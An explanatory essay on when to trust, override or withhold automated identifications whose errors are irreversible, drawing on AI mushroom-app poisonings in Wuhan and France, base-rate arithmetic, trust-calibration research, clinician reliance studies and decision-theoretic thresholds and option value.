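# When to trust, override or withhold an automated identification whose errors cannot be undone

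## What recognition systems do and which of their errors cannot be undone

A recognition system is software that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a scan, to a category or an identity. Phone apps use it to identify mushrooms and plants, police to identify faces, hospitals to mark possible tumours, and militaries to pick out targets. Most mistakes do little harm because somebody notices and corrects them. A few cannot be undone, because someone has eaten the mushroom or fired the weapon before the mistake is found. Anyone who builds or uses such a system therefore has to decide how far to rely on it, when a person should overrule it and when it should give no answer. The methods for deciding come from decision theory, the statistics of machine learning and experiments on how people interact with machines.

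In the Chinese city of Wuhan, a family of three picked wild mushrooms that looked like jizong, a prized edible species. To be safe, they checked them with an AI identification tool, which labelled them "non-toxic", and then cooked and ate them. *被AI识别为“无毒”后，一家三口吃下剧毒蘑菇，9岁男孩生死抢救8天* (2026), in the local daily 长江日报, reports that all three began vomiting. The mother used salt water to make her nine-year-old son bring up the meal, and he went to bed feeling better. By the next afternoon he was in intensive care, and he then developed acute liver failure from amatoxins, the poison of the death cap and its relatives. He recovered after eight days. *野蘑菇有毒吗？* (2026), on the news portal 新浪网, dates the meal to the Dragon Boat holiday in June.

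Later reports differ in ways that matter a little. In 荔枝新闻's *一家三口AI识菇中毒4岁女童进ICU一家三口轻信AI识菇吃完全中毒* (2026), from late July, the sick child is a four-year-old girl, the parents claim years of foraging experience, and the software gave no warning of poison. In August, 人民日报健康客户端's *一家三口AI识菇中毒，4岁女童进PICU* (2026) referred to the girl in its headline but a boy in its text, and said it was the boy's family who had foraging experience and received no warning. Probably two Wuhan families had similar accidents within weeks of each other and the press confused them, though a single badly misreported case would also fit. The earliest account doesn't mention foraging experience, and it says the tool gave a positive assurance. That is a worse fault than failing to warn, even if both families treated the result as permission to eat.

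### From picture to label

To a computer, a photograph is a grid of numbers. A modern recognition system passes that grid through a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose constants engineers have tuned on labelled pictures until the right category usually comes out highest. The network produces one raw number z for each category it has learned. A common last step, the softmax, turns the raw numbers into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1:

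score of category k = e^(z_k) / (sum of e^(z_j) over all categories j)

Suppose a network has only three categories, and its raw numbers are 4.0 for jizong, 2.5 for a deadly amanita and 0.5 for oyster mushroom. These convert to scores of about 0.80, 0.18 and 0.02. The designer then sets a threshold, the score above which the system gives an answer. If the threshold is 0.75, the user sees "jizong", but if it is 0.90, the user sees nothing or a request for a better picture. In face recognition, the score measures how alike two faces are, and a threshold again turns it into a yes or a no.

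A forager who reads only the label "jizong" does not learn that a lethal species came second with a score of 0.18. The label also doesn't show whether a score of 0.80 means that the system is right eight times in ten. It may not, because the arithmetic above does not make a score a probability.

张 and 胡 (2026), two reporters for the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, explain in *极其不靠谱！用AI技术识别蘑菇是否有毒风险很高* that the system usually compares the photograph with labelled mushroom pictures, chooses a species, and only then looks up whether that species is poisonous. A "non-toxic" result therefore applies to the mushroom in the basket only if the system has identified the species correctly. Wang Shouxian, one of the specialists they interviewed, said that the deadly amanita has a ring on its stem and a cup at its foot, while its lookalike, white jizong, has no ring and has a long false root that runs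 down to an insect nest. A photograph taken from above can easily miss the cup and the root.

### Four outcomes, and what rarity does to an alarm

When a system looks for one thing, such as a gun in a camera image, each case ends in one of four ways.

| | Gun in the image | No gun in the image |
|---|---|---|
| System raises an alarm | True positive | False positive (false alarm) |
| System stays silent | False negative (miss) | True negative |

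Two rates summarise performance. Sensitivity is the share of real guns that set off an alarm, calculated as true positives divided by the sum of true positives and false negatives. The false-alarm rate is the share of gun-free images that set one off, calculated as false positives divided by the sum of false positives and true negatives. Lowering the alarm threshold raises both rates, so a designer can usually reduce misses only by accepting more false alarms.

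The use of a recognition system determines which of its errors does lasting damage. If a system checks food for poison, the lasting damage comes from missing the poison, since a false positive only wastes a meal. If a weapon looks for enemy vehicles, a false positive can kill a bystander. Police who act on a false face match arrest the wrong person.

To judge how likely a particular alarm is to be correct, a user needs the system's detection rate, its false-alarm rate and the base rate, which is how common the thing is among the cases the system processes. If ten of a million camera images contain a gun, a detector that finds 99% of guns and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other images will raise about 1,010 alarms, of which about 10 will be correct.

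- Real guns flagged: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
- Gun-free images flagged: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
- Share of alarms that are real: 9.9 / (9.9 + 1,000) ≈ 1%

A detector that seems excellent therefore produces about a hundred false alarms for every real one. Gun-free images outnumber the others by a hundred thousand to one, so false alarms on even a tiny fraction of them far outnumber the ten guns. To make half the alarms real, the engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate a hundredfold, to about one image in 100,000. They could also use the same detector where guns are common. If one image in ten contained a gun, about 99% of its alarms would be correct.

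The base rate also affects how far to trust a detector when it raises no alarm, which is what matters to foragers. In the gun example, the detector misses an average of 0.1 guns among the roughly 999,000 images it passes, so about one passed image in ten million contains a gun. Poisonous mushrooms are far more common. Liu Yu, a researcher quoted by 张 and 胡, put China's recorded large fungi at around 4,000 species, with about 1,000 edible and 400 to 600 poisonous. South Korean agencies count only 17% of native mushrooms as confirmed edible, according to OECD's *South Korean Authorities Warn Against Using AI for Wild Mushroom Identification*. Suppose one photographed mushroom in three is poisonous and the app has the gun detector's error rates. Of 1,000 mushrooms, it would clear about 666 harmless ones and three or four poisonous ones, so roughly one "safe" result in 200 would be wrong. That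 makes the app's clearance a poor reason to eat a mushroom, even with error rates that make a missed gun very rare. This is only an illustration, since foragers don't sample species at random and real apps do worse than 99%.

### Errors that nobody can take back

An irreversible error is a wrong identification whose consequences cannot be undone once someone has acted on it. Irreversibility is separate from severity, which is how bad the harm is, and from likelihood, which is how often the error happens. The Wuhan boy's poisoning was severe and nearly killed him, but he recovered. A photo album that keeps tagging one twin as the other makes a likely error, but the user can fix it with a tap. If a surgeon removes a healthy organ because software marked a tumour in it, the error is irreversible. Removing a harmless mole for the same reason is just as irreversible, though it leaves only a small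 scar.

In real records, too, severe harm is often reversible. ANSES, the French food-safety agency, monitors mushroom poisoning every season, and its *Surveillance saisonnière des intoxications accidentelles par des champignons en France métropolitaine* (2023) lists 37 severe cases from all causes in the second half of 2022. Two patients died, three had lasting damage (one of them needed a liver transplant), and 31 recovered. The outcome of the remaining case is missing. Most of the severe poisonings were therefore reversible with hospital care. Whether harm is irreversible depends on the remedies within reach, so the same meal might cause a week's illness near an intensive care unit but death far from one.

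Deng Youping, the head of paediatrics at the Wuhan hospital that treated the boy, told 人民日报健康客户端 that amatoxin poisoning usually takes 6 to 12 hours to show. Vomiting and diarrhoea come first, and then the patient feels better for a day or two while the poison damages the liver. Someone who eats the wrong mushroom therefore learns of the mistake only after much of the chance to treat the poisoning has gone.

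A misidentified mushroom causes irreversible harm only when someone eats it. A walker who sees a deadly amanita labeled "jizong", an edible mushroom, and walks on is unharmed. OECD's *AI Misidentification of Mushroom Leads to User Poisoning in China* (2026) describes a user who relied on the chatbot Doubao to identify wild mushrooms. Doubao gave a wrong answer along with explicit warnings, but the user ate the mushrooms anyway and suffered acute kidney failure.

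Missed identifications also do harm through the acts that follow them. When a scan system misses a tumour, a doctor sends the patient home because the result was clear, and the tumour grows. Fully automatic systems are a harder case, since the software may trigger the act with no person in between. But identifying and acting are still separate steps, and an engineer can require a much higher score for firing than for drawing a box on a screen.

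The same output can therefore be good enough for one purpose but not for another. French authorities ask people to photograph the mushrooms they pick before cooking them, so that experts can work out later what a patient ate. In 2022 mycologists had photographs for 469 of the meals that poisoned people, and could name the mushrooms in 377 of them. A photograph is decent evidence for a toxicologist who would otherwise have to guess at a treatment, but weak evidence for someone deciding whether to eat the mushrooms, who could leave them alone.

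### What the French records show

French poison centres recorded 1,923 mushroom poisonings between July and December 2022. Thirty of the people poisoned, who had shared 19 meals, had used a phone app to identify what they picked, compared with six the year before.

ANSES links neither of that season's two deaths to an app, but The Connexion's *Warning as 600 poisonings from wild mushrooms in France since July* (2023) reported that apps were implicated in 30 poisonings "and in two cases people died". Both victims believed they were eating edible agarics, one of them got the mushrooms from a friend, and there was no photograph to show what either had eaten. ANSES's own public notice, *Mushroom season* (2023), mentions the deaths and the apps within a few lines of each other, which may explain the confusion.

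The figure of thirty counts people who used an app, whether or not the app was wrong. Investigators knew both the app's answer and an expert's for only three of the 19 meals. In two of them, the app had confused an edible species with a poisonous one (a parasol mushroom with a toxic lepiota, and a fairy-ring mushroom with a livid entoloma). In the third, the app correctly identified a species that needs thorough cooking. There is therefore firm evidence of two app errors that season. The number of other errors is unknown because the records often lacked information on how people had identified their mushrooms.

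The figures can't be used to rank the methods either. Among poisoned meals where the picker had tried to identify the harvest, a pharmacist had checked 31 and an app 19. This doesn't show that pharmacists are more dangerous, because a comparison would require knowing how many harvests each method cleared without anyone falling ill. This is the base-rate problem again, and poison centres cannot count those harvests. Three quarters of the pickers whose habits were recorded had checked nothing.

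Concern about mushroom identification apps grew in autumn 2026. Service-Public's *Mushroom picking* (2026), a French government notice, reported nearly 500 poisonings in September and over 200 more by mid-October, and added that poison centres had traced some misidentifications to wrong answers from apps. In November, *Why AI might be behind a surge in cases of mushroom poisoning* (Yang, 2026) reported that French toxicovigilance specialists suspected AI identification was behind a jump in cases. *Cueillette de champignons* (Leduc, 2026) reported that the Bordeaux poison centre counted 211 cases in its region in October 2026, against 74 a year earlier, and that its head, Magali Labadie, wants people to stop using apps to check a harvest altogether.

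The advice is sound whatever caused the rise, but the rise is weaker evidence against AI than the headlines imply. Mushroom poisonings vary widely from year to year, which ANSES attributes mainly to weather. The national count for October rose from 293 in 2018 to 1,157 in 2019, two years before the agency found its six app users. September 2017 had 493 cases, about the same as September 2026. The Bordeaux region accounted for 16.9% of poisoned meals in 2022. If that share held in October of that year, the region had roughly 170 cases that month. By comparison, 211 is high but not extraordinary, and part of the tripling may be due to a low count in 2025.

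Boursorama's *Manger du moisi, c'est grave ?* (2026) describes thousands of people flooding French poison centres with calls since the summer because a quick AI search made them anxious, so a rise in calls is not a sign of more poisonings. The seasonal statistics count only people with symptoms, so these calls don't enter them directly, though worried callers with a mild stomach ache might be counted. The poison centres' own findings make clear that apps misled some foragers in 2026, but not how many. That number can't be worked out from the total for October without knowing how many people had relied on an app and what answer each of them got. Since 2022, the poison centres have used a questionnaire to ask callers how they identified their mushrooms.

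## What it means to trust a classifier the right amount

Asking poisoned foragers how they identified their mushrooms shows what they relied on, but not how much they trusted it, because people sometimes rely on things they distrust. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review whose definitions researchers still use, describes trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". The agent can be a person or a machine, including a classifier, which is a system that sorts inputs into a fixed list of categories. Reliance is behaviour, such as eating a mushroom because an app labelled it edible. Trustworthiness is how well the system does the job the user needs done.

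Trust influences reliance but doesn't fully determine it. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, or distrust it but have no alternative. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared people's stated willingness to rely on an AI adviser with how often they followed its advice. The correlation was 0.43, so stated willingness accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour. The experiment concerned language models, but it gives reason for caution about any survey that asks users how much they trust a recognition system.

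### Misuse, disuse and the match between trust and capability

In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguish misuse, which is overreliance on automation, from disuse, which is neglecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers.

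According to Parasuraman and Riley, false alarms commonly cause disuse, often because designers ignore the base rate when they trade false alarms against misses. If guards stop looking at the gun detector's alarms because nearly all are false, they are disusing it, but most of the blame belongs to whoever chose the threshold. Parasuraman and Riley also use "abuse" to mean automating a task without due regard for how this affects the people who work with it.

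Lee and See describe how well trust matches capability in terms of calibration, resolution and specificity. Calibration is how closely a person's trust matches what the system can do. Too much trust leads to misuse, and too little leads to disuse. This differs from score calibration, which is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Resolution is how finely trust varies with capability, so a user who trusts a 60%-accurate app almost as much as a 99%-accurate one has poor resolution. Specificity is how much trust depends on the particular function and moment. A user with high functional specificity might trust an app on ferns but not on mushrooms, and one with high temporal specificity would trust it less as the light fades.

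Trusting a classifier the right amount doesn't necessarily mean trusting it less. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%. Lee and See tentatively suggest that trusting people adjust their trust better when a machine's capability changes.

### Following a 95%-accurate system every time

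Suppose an app names 95% of mushrooms correctly, and a user who knows this accepts every name it gives. The user's trust is well calibrated on average, but they accept every mistake the app makes. Over 20 mushrooms, the chance of accepting at least one wrong name is about 64% (1 − 0.95^20, if the errors are independent). That risk may be acceptable to someone labelling holiday photographs, but it is too high for someone cooking the mushrooms, because knowing the app's average accuracy doesn't help them find a wrong name before they eat.

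Better resolution and specificity would remove some of these errors. The 95% might be an average of 99% on distinctive species, which appear in nine out of ten photographs, and 59% on species with dangerous lookalikes (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.59 = 0.95). A user who ignored the app on species with lookalikes would avoid about four fifths of its errors and lose its answer on only a tenth of the photographs. But the user has to know that the mushroom in hand has a lookalike, and someone who has just mistaken a deadly amanita for jizong may not know this.

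Even on the lookalikes the app is right about six times in ten, so a user who knows the mushroom is a lookalike still can't tell whether this particular label is correct. How much to expect of the user depends on how we grade reliance. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) separates outcome-graded reliance, which is appropriate only if the person follows right advice and rejects wrong advice, from strategy-graded reliance, which is appropriate if the person's policy was sensible given what they could know. Always following the app can pass the strategy test, provided the user has no better information and all errors are equally harmful, but it fails the outcome test five times in a hundred.

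Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, adopt the outcome standard in its strictest form: under perfect calibration, the person can tell when the AI is right and when it is wrong. They measure the shortfall as lost reward:

trust calibration distance = (total reward from the best possible decisions) − (total reward actually obtained)

An advantage of this measure for irreversible errors is that a researcher can count one poisoning as heavily as a thousand wasted baskets. Its weakness is that it also penalizes the user for mistakes nobody could have detected. The strategy standard seems fairer for judging a person, but outcomes matter more when deciding whether to give people a system, because a forager can follow a sensible policy and still be poisoned.

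To do better than always following the app, the user needs evidence about the case that the app's answer doesn't already contain, and must be able to interpret it before acting. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps only if it lets the person verify the answer. In one of their examples, an AI says a maze has a way out and highlights the route. Checking the route is much faster than finding it, so the person can catch the AI's mistakes without solving every maze.

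Fok and Weld compared 29 published results. In the five where the explanation allowed verification, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The other 24 showed no such gain, except for three unclear cases in which the AI's advice and confidence score had worked without any explanation. All three image-classification studies were among the 24. Fok and Weld knew the results when they sorted the explanations, so the split is weaker evidence than it looks, but it is plausible that explanations help when people can use them to check the AI's answer. A forager who digs up the whole stem and finds a cup at its foot has a good reason to reject "jizong", however high the app's score. Not finding a cup is much weaker evidence that the mushroom is safe.

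### Measuring appropriate reliance

Accuracy and agreement are the easiest things to measure, but neither is enough to show that a person trusts a classifier the right amount. A person who agrees with a system may have reached the same answer alone. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies, 20 of which dealt with this by asking participants to answer both before and after seeing the AI's advice.

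Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, use the two answers to calculate a pair of measures:

- Relative AI reliance = wrong answers dropped for correct advice / all cases in which the person began wrong and the advice was correct
- Relative self-reliance = right answers kept against wrong advice / all cases in which the person began right and the advice was wrong

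In this example, a forager must call each of 100 mushrooms edible or poisonous. The forager alone gets 80 right, the app gets 95 right, and their errors are independent. The last three columns show how many final answers are correct under different ways of using the app.

| Forager's first answer | App's label | Cases | Always follows | Checks | Ignores the app |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 76 | 76 | 76 | 76 |
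| Wrong | Right | 19 | 19 | 15 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 4 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | | 100 | 95 | 94 | 80 |

The forager who always follows the app has a relative AI reliance of 100% (19 of 19) and a relative self-reliance of 0% (0 of 4). For the forager who always ignores it, the figures are 0% and 100%. The forager who checks the app's answers has 79% (15 of 19) and 75% (3 of 4), but gets one fewer answer right than the forager who always follows the app.

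This happens because the app is right in 19 of the 23 cases where the two disagree. Those odds are nearly five to one against the forager, so a hunch isn't enough reason to override the app. If the forager could always tell which identification was right, the total would rise to 99. Checking can therefore help, but only if the check is good.

Accuracy also doesn't measure how much harm each error does. Suppose the four correct labels the checker rejected were on edible mushrooms, and the three wrong labels the checker caught were on poisonous ones. The checker has then wasted four mushrooms and prevented three poisonings, which is an excellent result despite the lower accuracy.

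The hundred cases in the example provide only four tests of self-reliance, so one mistake changes the figure by 25 percentage points. Researchers who want to study how people handle wrong advice from an accurate system therefore need many more cases, or they have to plant errors, which makes the system less accurate than the one they wanted to study.

Real participants often do worse than the imaginary checker. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode incorrect AI advice in only 38% to 40% of trials. Overconfidence can cause the opposite mistake. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023), a study of 249 people, found that those who overrated their own performance tended to rely too little on the AI.

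A design change can also improve one measure and worsen the other. *Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)* describes an image-classification experiment with 126 participants, in which showing explanations alongside confidence scores raised relative self-reliance and lowered relative AI reliance. A researcher who reported only one of these measures could have called the display a success or a failure, depending on which one.

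Both measures leave out cases in which the person and the system make the same mistake. The Wuhan family already thought their mushrooms were jizong, and the tool's "non-toxic" label fit that belief. They had no right answer to keep or drop, so neither measure would count their accident. Raees and Papangelis show that such a case counts as over-reliance under an older approach, which looks only at the advice and the final answer, and as "detrimental reliance" under a third. Leaving out these cases is a serious flaw when errors are irreversible, because a false confirmation can remove the doubt that would have stopped someone from acting.

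### Influence on clinicians

Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, try to measure how far a system changes people's minds, including how confident they are. They applied their measures to four medical studies. They report a total of 330 clinicians and over 15,000 decisions, but the participant numbers they list add up to 314. About 12,000 of the decisions come from endoscopy. In every study the clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then gave a final one.

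| | Endoscopy | X-ray | ECG | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 274 | 7 | 21 | 12 |
| Accuracy of the AI | 80% | 78% | 70% | 80% |
| Final answers that matched the AI's | 81% | 72% | 79% | 71% |
| Errors among those matching answers | 11% | 4% | 27% | 9% |
| Answers changed after seeing the AI's | 8% | 24% | 10% | 6% |
| Influence index | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.00 |

The influence index is the chance-corrected agreement between clinician and AI after the advice, minus the same measure before it. Agreement was high everywhere, but few clinicians changed their answers, so most of the agreement existed before the advice. Agreement did not ensure safety either, since more than a quarter of the final diagnoses that matched the AI's in the ECG study were wrong.

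Across all four studies, clinicians who began with a wrong answer and received correct advice kept their answer nearly twice as often as they changed it. Those who began with a right answer and received wrong advice kept it about five times as often as they changed it. These clinicians were therefore more prone to disuse than misuse. Less experienced clinicians changed their answers more readily. Novices reading ECGs with plain AI advice changed a quarter of their answers, while experts changed 6%.

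Some of the new measures should be interpreted cautiously. When clinician and AI are both right, Campagner and colleagues count the case as appropriate reliance only if the clinician becomes more confident, so a radiologist who is right and already certain counts as a failure. This probably helps to explain why the MRI radiologists, who were 79% accurate on their own, scored only 0.28 out of 1 for appropriate reliance. Their influence index of zero is also odd, because the index is positive for every subgroup of the same radiologists.

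The reported benefit also looks too high. Campagner and colleagues estimate that AI support prevents one error in every 19 MRI diagnoses, using a formula based on the standardised difference in accuracy. But the radiologists changed only 6% of their answers, and for every 100 changes there were just 18 more improvements than deteriorations, so the net gain was about one correct diagnosis in 90.

Using confidence is still a real advance, because the measure can credit a clinician who becomes less sure when both they and the AI are wrong. The results are hard to generalise because the AI was simulated in three of the studies, the seven X-ray readers judged only 12 images each, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. Campagner and colleagues present the studies mainly as a demonstration of their measures, and warn against generalising the findings blindly.

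### When the right amount of trust is the wrong goal

In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (October 2026), Benk and Sokol object to trust calibration as a general goal. They accept it for "small-world" problems, where people can list the options, the possible states of the world and the consequences. In "large-world" problems, some of these are unknown or unknowable, and the person's aims may change along the way.

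In one example, a hiker reaches a fork in fog, with a storm coming. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter. The path is shorter, but it has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The hiker was right to trust the tool about distance. Waiting, turning back or asking someone experienced might have been better than taking either path, but even perfectly calibrated trust in the tool would not have brought up those options.

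Benk and Sokol argue that trust calibration presupposes a known correct answer, a stable standard for judging the system and a fixed set of choices. When these are missing, they argue, decision theory can help by assigning probabilities and values to the outcomes, but only after someone has settled what the outcomes and aims are. They propose judging a decision by its process instead, but admit that this would make the injured hiker's choice successful, which most people would find absurd.

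Most recognition tasks are close to the small-world end. A mushroom belongs to a species regardless of how the forager or the app identifies it, and an expert with the whole specimen can often determine which. So it makes sense to say that an app is right 95% of the time and to ask whether its users know that. The objection is stronger when the input belongs to none of the categories the system learned, or when the category itself depends on judgement, as when a weapon must distinguish a combatant from a civilian.

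In one of the French poisonings described earlier, the app correctly named a species that needs thorough cooking. Trust in the app's identification would have been justified, and people still fell ill. Calibrated trust is a sensible aim when identifying a species, but the decision to eat it also depends on how it is prepared, the eater's health and whether other food is available.

Benk and Sokol also point out that accepting a system's advice is a form of delegation, which is only one way of coping with uncertainty. Another is to adopt a rule in advance, such as the one the head of the Bordeaux poison centre proposed when she asked people to stop using apps to check mushrooms they have picked. A forager who follows this rule doesn't need to know how accurate the app is, but will leave a few edible mushrooms behind.

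## How sure is sure enough when one error is far worse than the other

Leaving a few edible mushrooms behind is worthwhile if eating a poisonous one is much worse than wasting an edible one. Decision theory converts how much worse it is into a threshold, the probability of edibility above which it makes sense to eat the mushroom.

### The threshold for eating

Let p be the probability that a mushroom is edible, C the cost of eating a poisonous one and c the cost of discarding a good one. Correct choices cost nothing. The forager has two options:

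- Eat: expected cost = (1 − p) × C
- Discard: expected cost = p × c

Eating is better when (1 − p)C is smaller than pc. Adding pC to both sides gives C < p(C + c), so the forager should eat only if

p > C / (C + c)

Only the ratio of C to c affects the threshold, so both can be measured in any common unit. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%.

FungiCLEF 2024, the fungus contest in the LifeCLEF series of automatic species recognition competitions, set a penalty of 100 for calling a poisonous species edible and 1 for calling an edible one poisonous. With those penalties, the threshold for calling a species edible is a probability of 100/101, or 99.0%, that it is edible.

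The network in the earlier example gave jizong a score of 0.80, a deadly amanita 0.18 and oyster mushroom 0.02. If these scores were true probabilities, the mushroom would have a 0.82 chance of being edible. The expected loss would be 18 from eating it and 0.82 from discarding it, so the forager should discard it even though it is probably edible. The total probability of all edible species matters more than which species scores highest. An even split between two edible species is a better reason to eat the mushroom than 0.95 for jizong and 0.05 for the amanita.

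Assigning the same loss to every poisonous species is crude, because a meal of death caps is much worse than a typical poisoning. Only about one in a thousand of the French poisonings was fatal, so most were much less bad than a death. A forager can instead give each species its own loss, multiply it by the probability of that species, and add the results. If a meal is worth ten dollars and a death counts as a loss of ten million, the ratio for a deadly species is a million to one. The threshold is then 99.9999%, or about one chance in a million of being wrong.

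*Overview of FungiCLEF 2023* (Picek, Šulc and colleagues, 2023) reports that the winning system called 5.31% of poisonous specimens edible and 2.05% of edible ones poisonous. One sentence in the overview swaps these rates, but the average costs of all four finalists fit only the version given here. Those costs also imply that about 2.5% of the test cases were poisonous, so roughly one "edible" verdict in 700 was wrong. That is good enough if calling a poisonous specimen edible is a hundred times worse than the reverse error. If it is a million times worse, the error rate is more than a thousand times too high. If a third of the specimens had been poisonous, about one "edible" verdict in 38 would have been wrong, which is too many even at a hundred to one.

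The 2023 contest scored the same entries under several sets of costs, and Picek and colleagues noted that no team with a published method had adjusted its decisions to each set. The winner added a training penalty meant to improve the recognition of poisonous species. But a designer with trustworthy probabilities can change the costs without retraining, by putting the new values of C and c into the formula.

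### The same small risk, taken many times

A forager who takes 100 independent 1% risks of poisoning has a 63% chance of being poisoned at least once (1 − 0.99^100). The table gives the same calculation for people who always eat at exactly their risk threshold.

| Cost of poisoning, in wasted mushrooms | Eat only above | Largest acceptable chance of poison | Chance of at least one poisoning in 100 meals |
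|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 1 in 4 | Almost 100% |
| 100 | 99.0% | 1 in 101 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 99.99% | 1 in 10,001 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9999% | 1 in 1,000,001 | 0.01% |

For a given ratio of harm between the two errors, repeating the decision doesn't change how sure someone needs to be, as long as the harms simply add up. But thinking about repeated decisions does help people see whether they believe the ratio. If eating a poisonous mushroom is 100 times as bad as throwing away a good one, a forager should be indifferent between throwing away 100 good mushrooms and eating them along with one poisonous one. Anyone who finds that trade absurd believes the ratio is higher than 100 to one.

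Someone who dies at the third meal loses everything that would have come after it, so the losses from fatal errors don't simply add up, and C has to include that lost future. It is often easier to set a limit for the whole series. To keep the risk of death over 100 meals below 1%, the forager must keep the risk at each meal below about one in 10,000.

A designer has to count meals across all users. If a million people each take a one-in-a-million risk once, the chance that at least one of them is poisoned is again about 63%, even though each took a risk most people would accept.

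### Why waiting has a value of its own

The formula assumes that the forager must eat or discard the mushroom now. Often the forager can also keep it until somebody knows more. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed why this option deserves extra weight when one of the choices is irreversible, and Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

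Their problem was land. A planner can develop a piece of wild land now or preserve it and decide again later, when more is known about what it is worth. Development is permanent, so only the planner who preserves the land can use the new information. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, noted that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, had ignored this by replacing the uncertain future benefits with their average and choosing at once. The value they left out is

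option value = E[max(develop, preserve)] − max(E[develop], E[preserve])

where E stands for the average over what the planner might learn. The first term is the average result of learning and then choosing, and the second is the result of choosing first. The difference is never negative, since a planner who learns nothing useful can still make the original choice.

Suppose a mushroom is 99.5% likely to be edible. Eating it if it is poisonous would be a loss of 100, and throwing it away if it is edible would be a loss of 1. An expert who is always right can look at it tomorrow, but keeping it overnight would mean a loss of 0.1 in freshness.

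| | If edible (99.5%) | If poisonous (0.5%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat now | 0 | 100 | 0.5 |
| Discard now | 1 | 0 | 0.995 |
| Keep it and ask the expert | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The mushroom passes the 99.0% threshold, so with only two options the forager should eat it. With the expert available, waiting is better by 0.4, which is the option value of 0.5 minus 0.1 for lost freshness. Eating at once now makes sense only above 99.9%, where its expected loss drops below 0.1.

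The threshold is higher when an expert is coming because only someone who hasn't eaten the mushroom can act on the expert's answer. The size of the loss can't explain the difference, since the loss from poisoning is 100 either way. If a hospital could completely reverse the poisoning the next day, with a loss of only 2, eating now would have an expected loss of 0.01 and there would be no point in waiting.

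This holds even if the forager isn't timid, because the calculation uses only average losses. But OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains that delay gains nothing if the uncertainty can't be resolved. If no expert is coming, keeping the mushroom in the fridge overnight only makes it less fresh. The option value can also be small compared with the ordinary losses. In a study of Costa Rican forests that OECD describes, the option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than getting the forest's conventional values right. Foragers, too, should probably check first whether their C is realistic.

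The mushroom example also has a lower limit. If the chance that the mushroom is edible is below 10%, the forager should discard it at once, because so small a chance doesn't justify even the slight inconvenience of waiting. Doctors face the same kind of choice. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower one, treats without further tests above the upper one, and tests in between. Both thresholds depend on how reliable and how risky the test is.

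### When delay does the damage

Waiting is not always the cautious choice. Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs only one way. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, treats reversibility as a matter of degree and warns that delay can mean losing the chance to act.

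*FungiTastic* (Picek, Janoušková and colleagues, 2024), which introduces a large set of mushroom images, compares the two possible errors in treating a snakebite. Needless antivenom may be unpleasant, but leaving a venomous bite untreated is far worse. Suppose an app calls the snake harmless, but there is a 10% chance that it is venomous. Needless antivenom does 5 units of harm, and an untreated venomous bite does 100, all of which prompt treatment prevents. An expert can identify the snake from a photograph in a few hours, but by then a venomous bite will have done 60 units of harm.

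- Treat now: 0.9 × 5 = 4.5
- Wait for the expert, then treat if necessary: 0.1 × 60 = 6
- Never treat: 0.1 × 100 = 10

Treating now is best, even though the snake is probably harmless. If the venom worked more slowly and the delay did damage worth only 20, the expected harm from waiting would be 2, and waiting would be the better choice. The two options are equally good when the delay does damage worth 45. The right choice depends on how fast the harm grows compared with how fast the information arrives, and a rule such as "when in doubt, wait" ignores both. The OECD finds the same conflict in climate policy, where neither the money spent on cutting emissions nor a stable climate can be recovered once lost.

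Sometimes a third option keeps both choices open. A snakebite patient who travels to hospital while someone identifies the snake can still go without antivenom, but will get it sooner if the snake turns out to be venomous.

### Who should choose the costs

Somebody has to decide how bad each error is, because nothing in a photograph determines C or c. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s over whether the expert who supplies the evidence should make that decision.

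Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists can't avoid making value judgements. They have to accept or reject hypotheses that evidence never makes certain, so they must decide when the evidence is strong enough. That depends on how serious a mistake would be. For example, they should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Philosophers now call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". If Rudner is right, choosing a threshold is an ethical judgement even when it looks like a technical setting.

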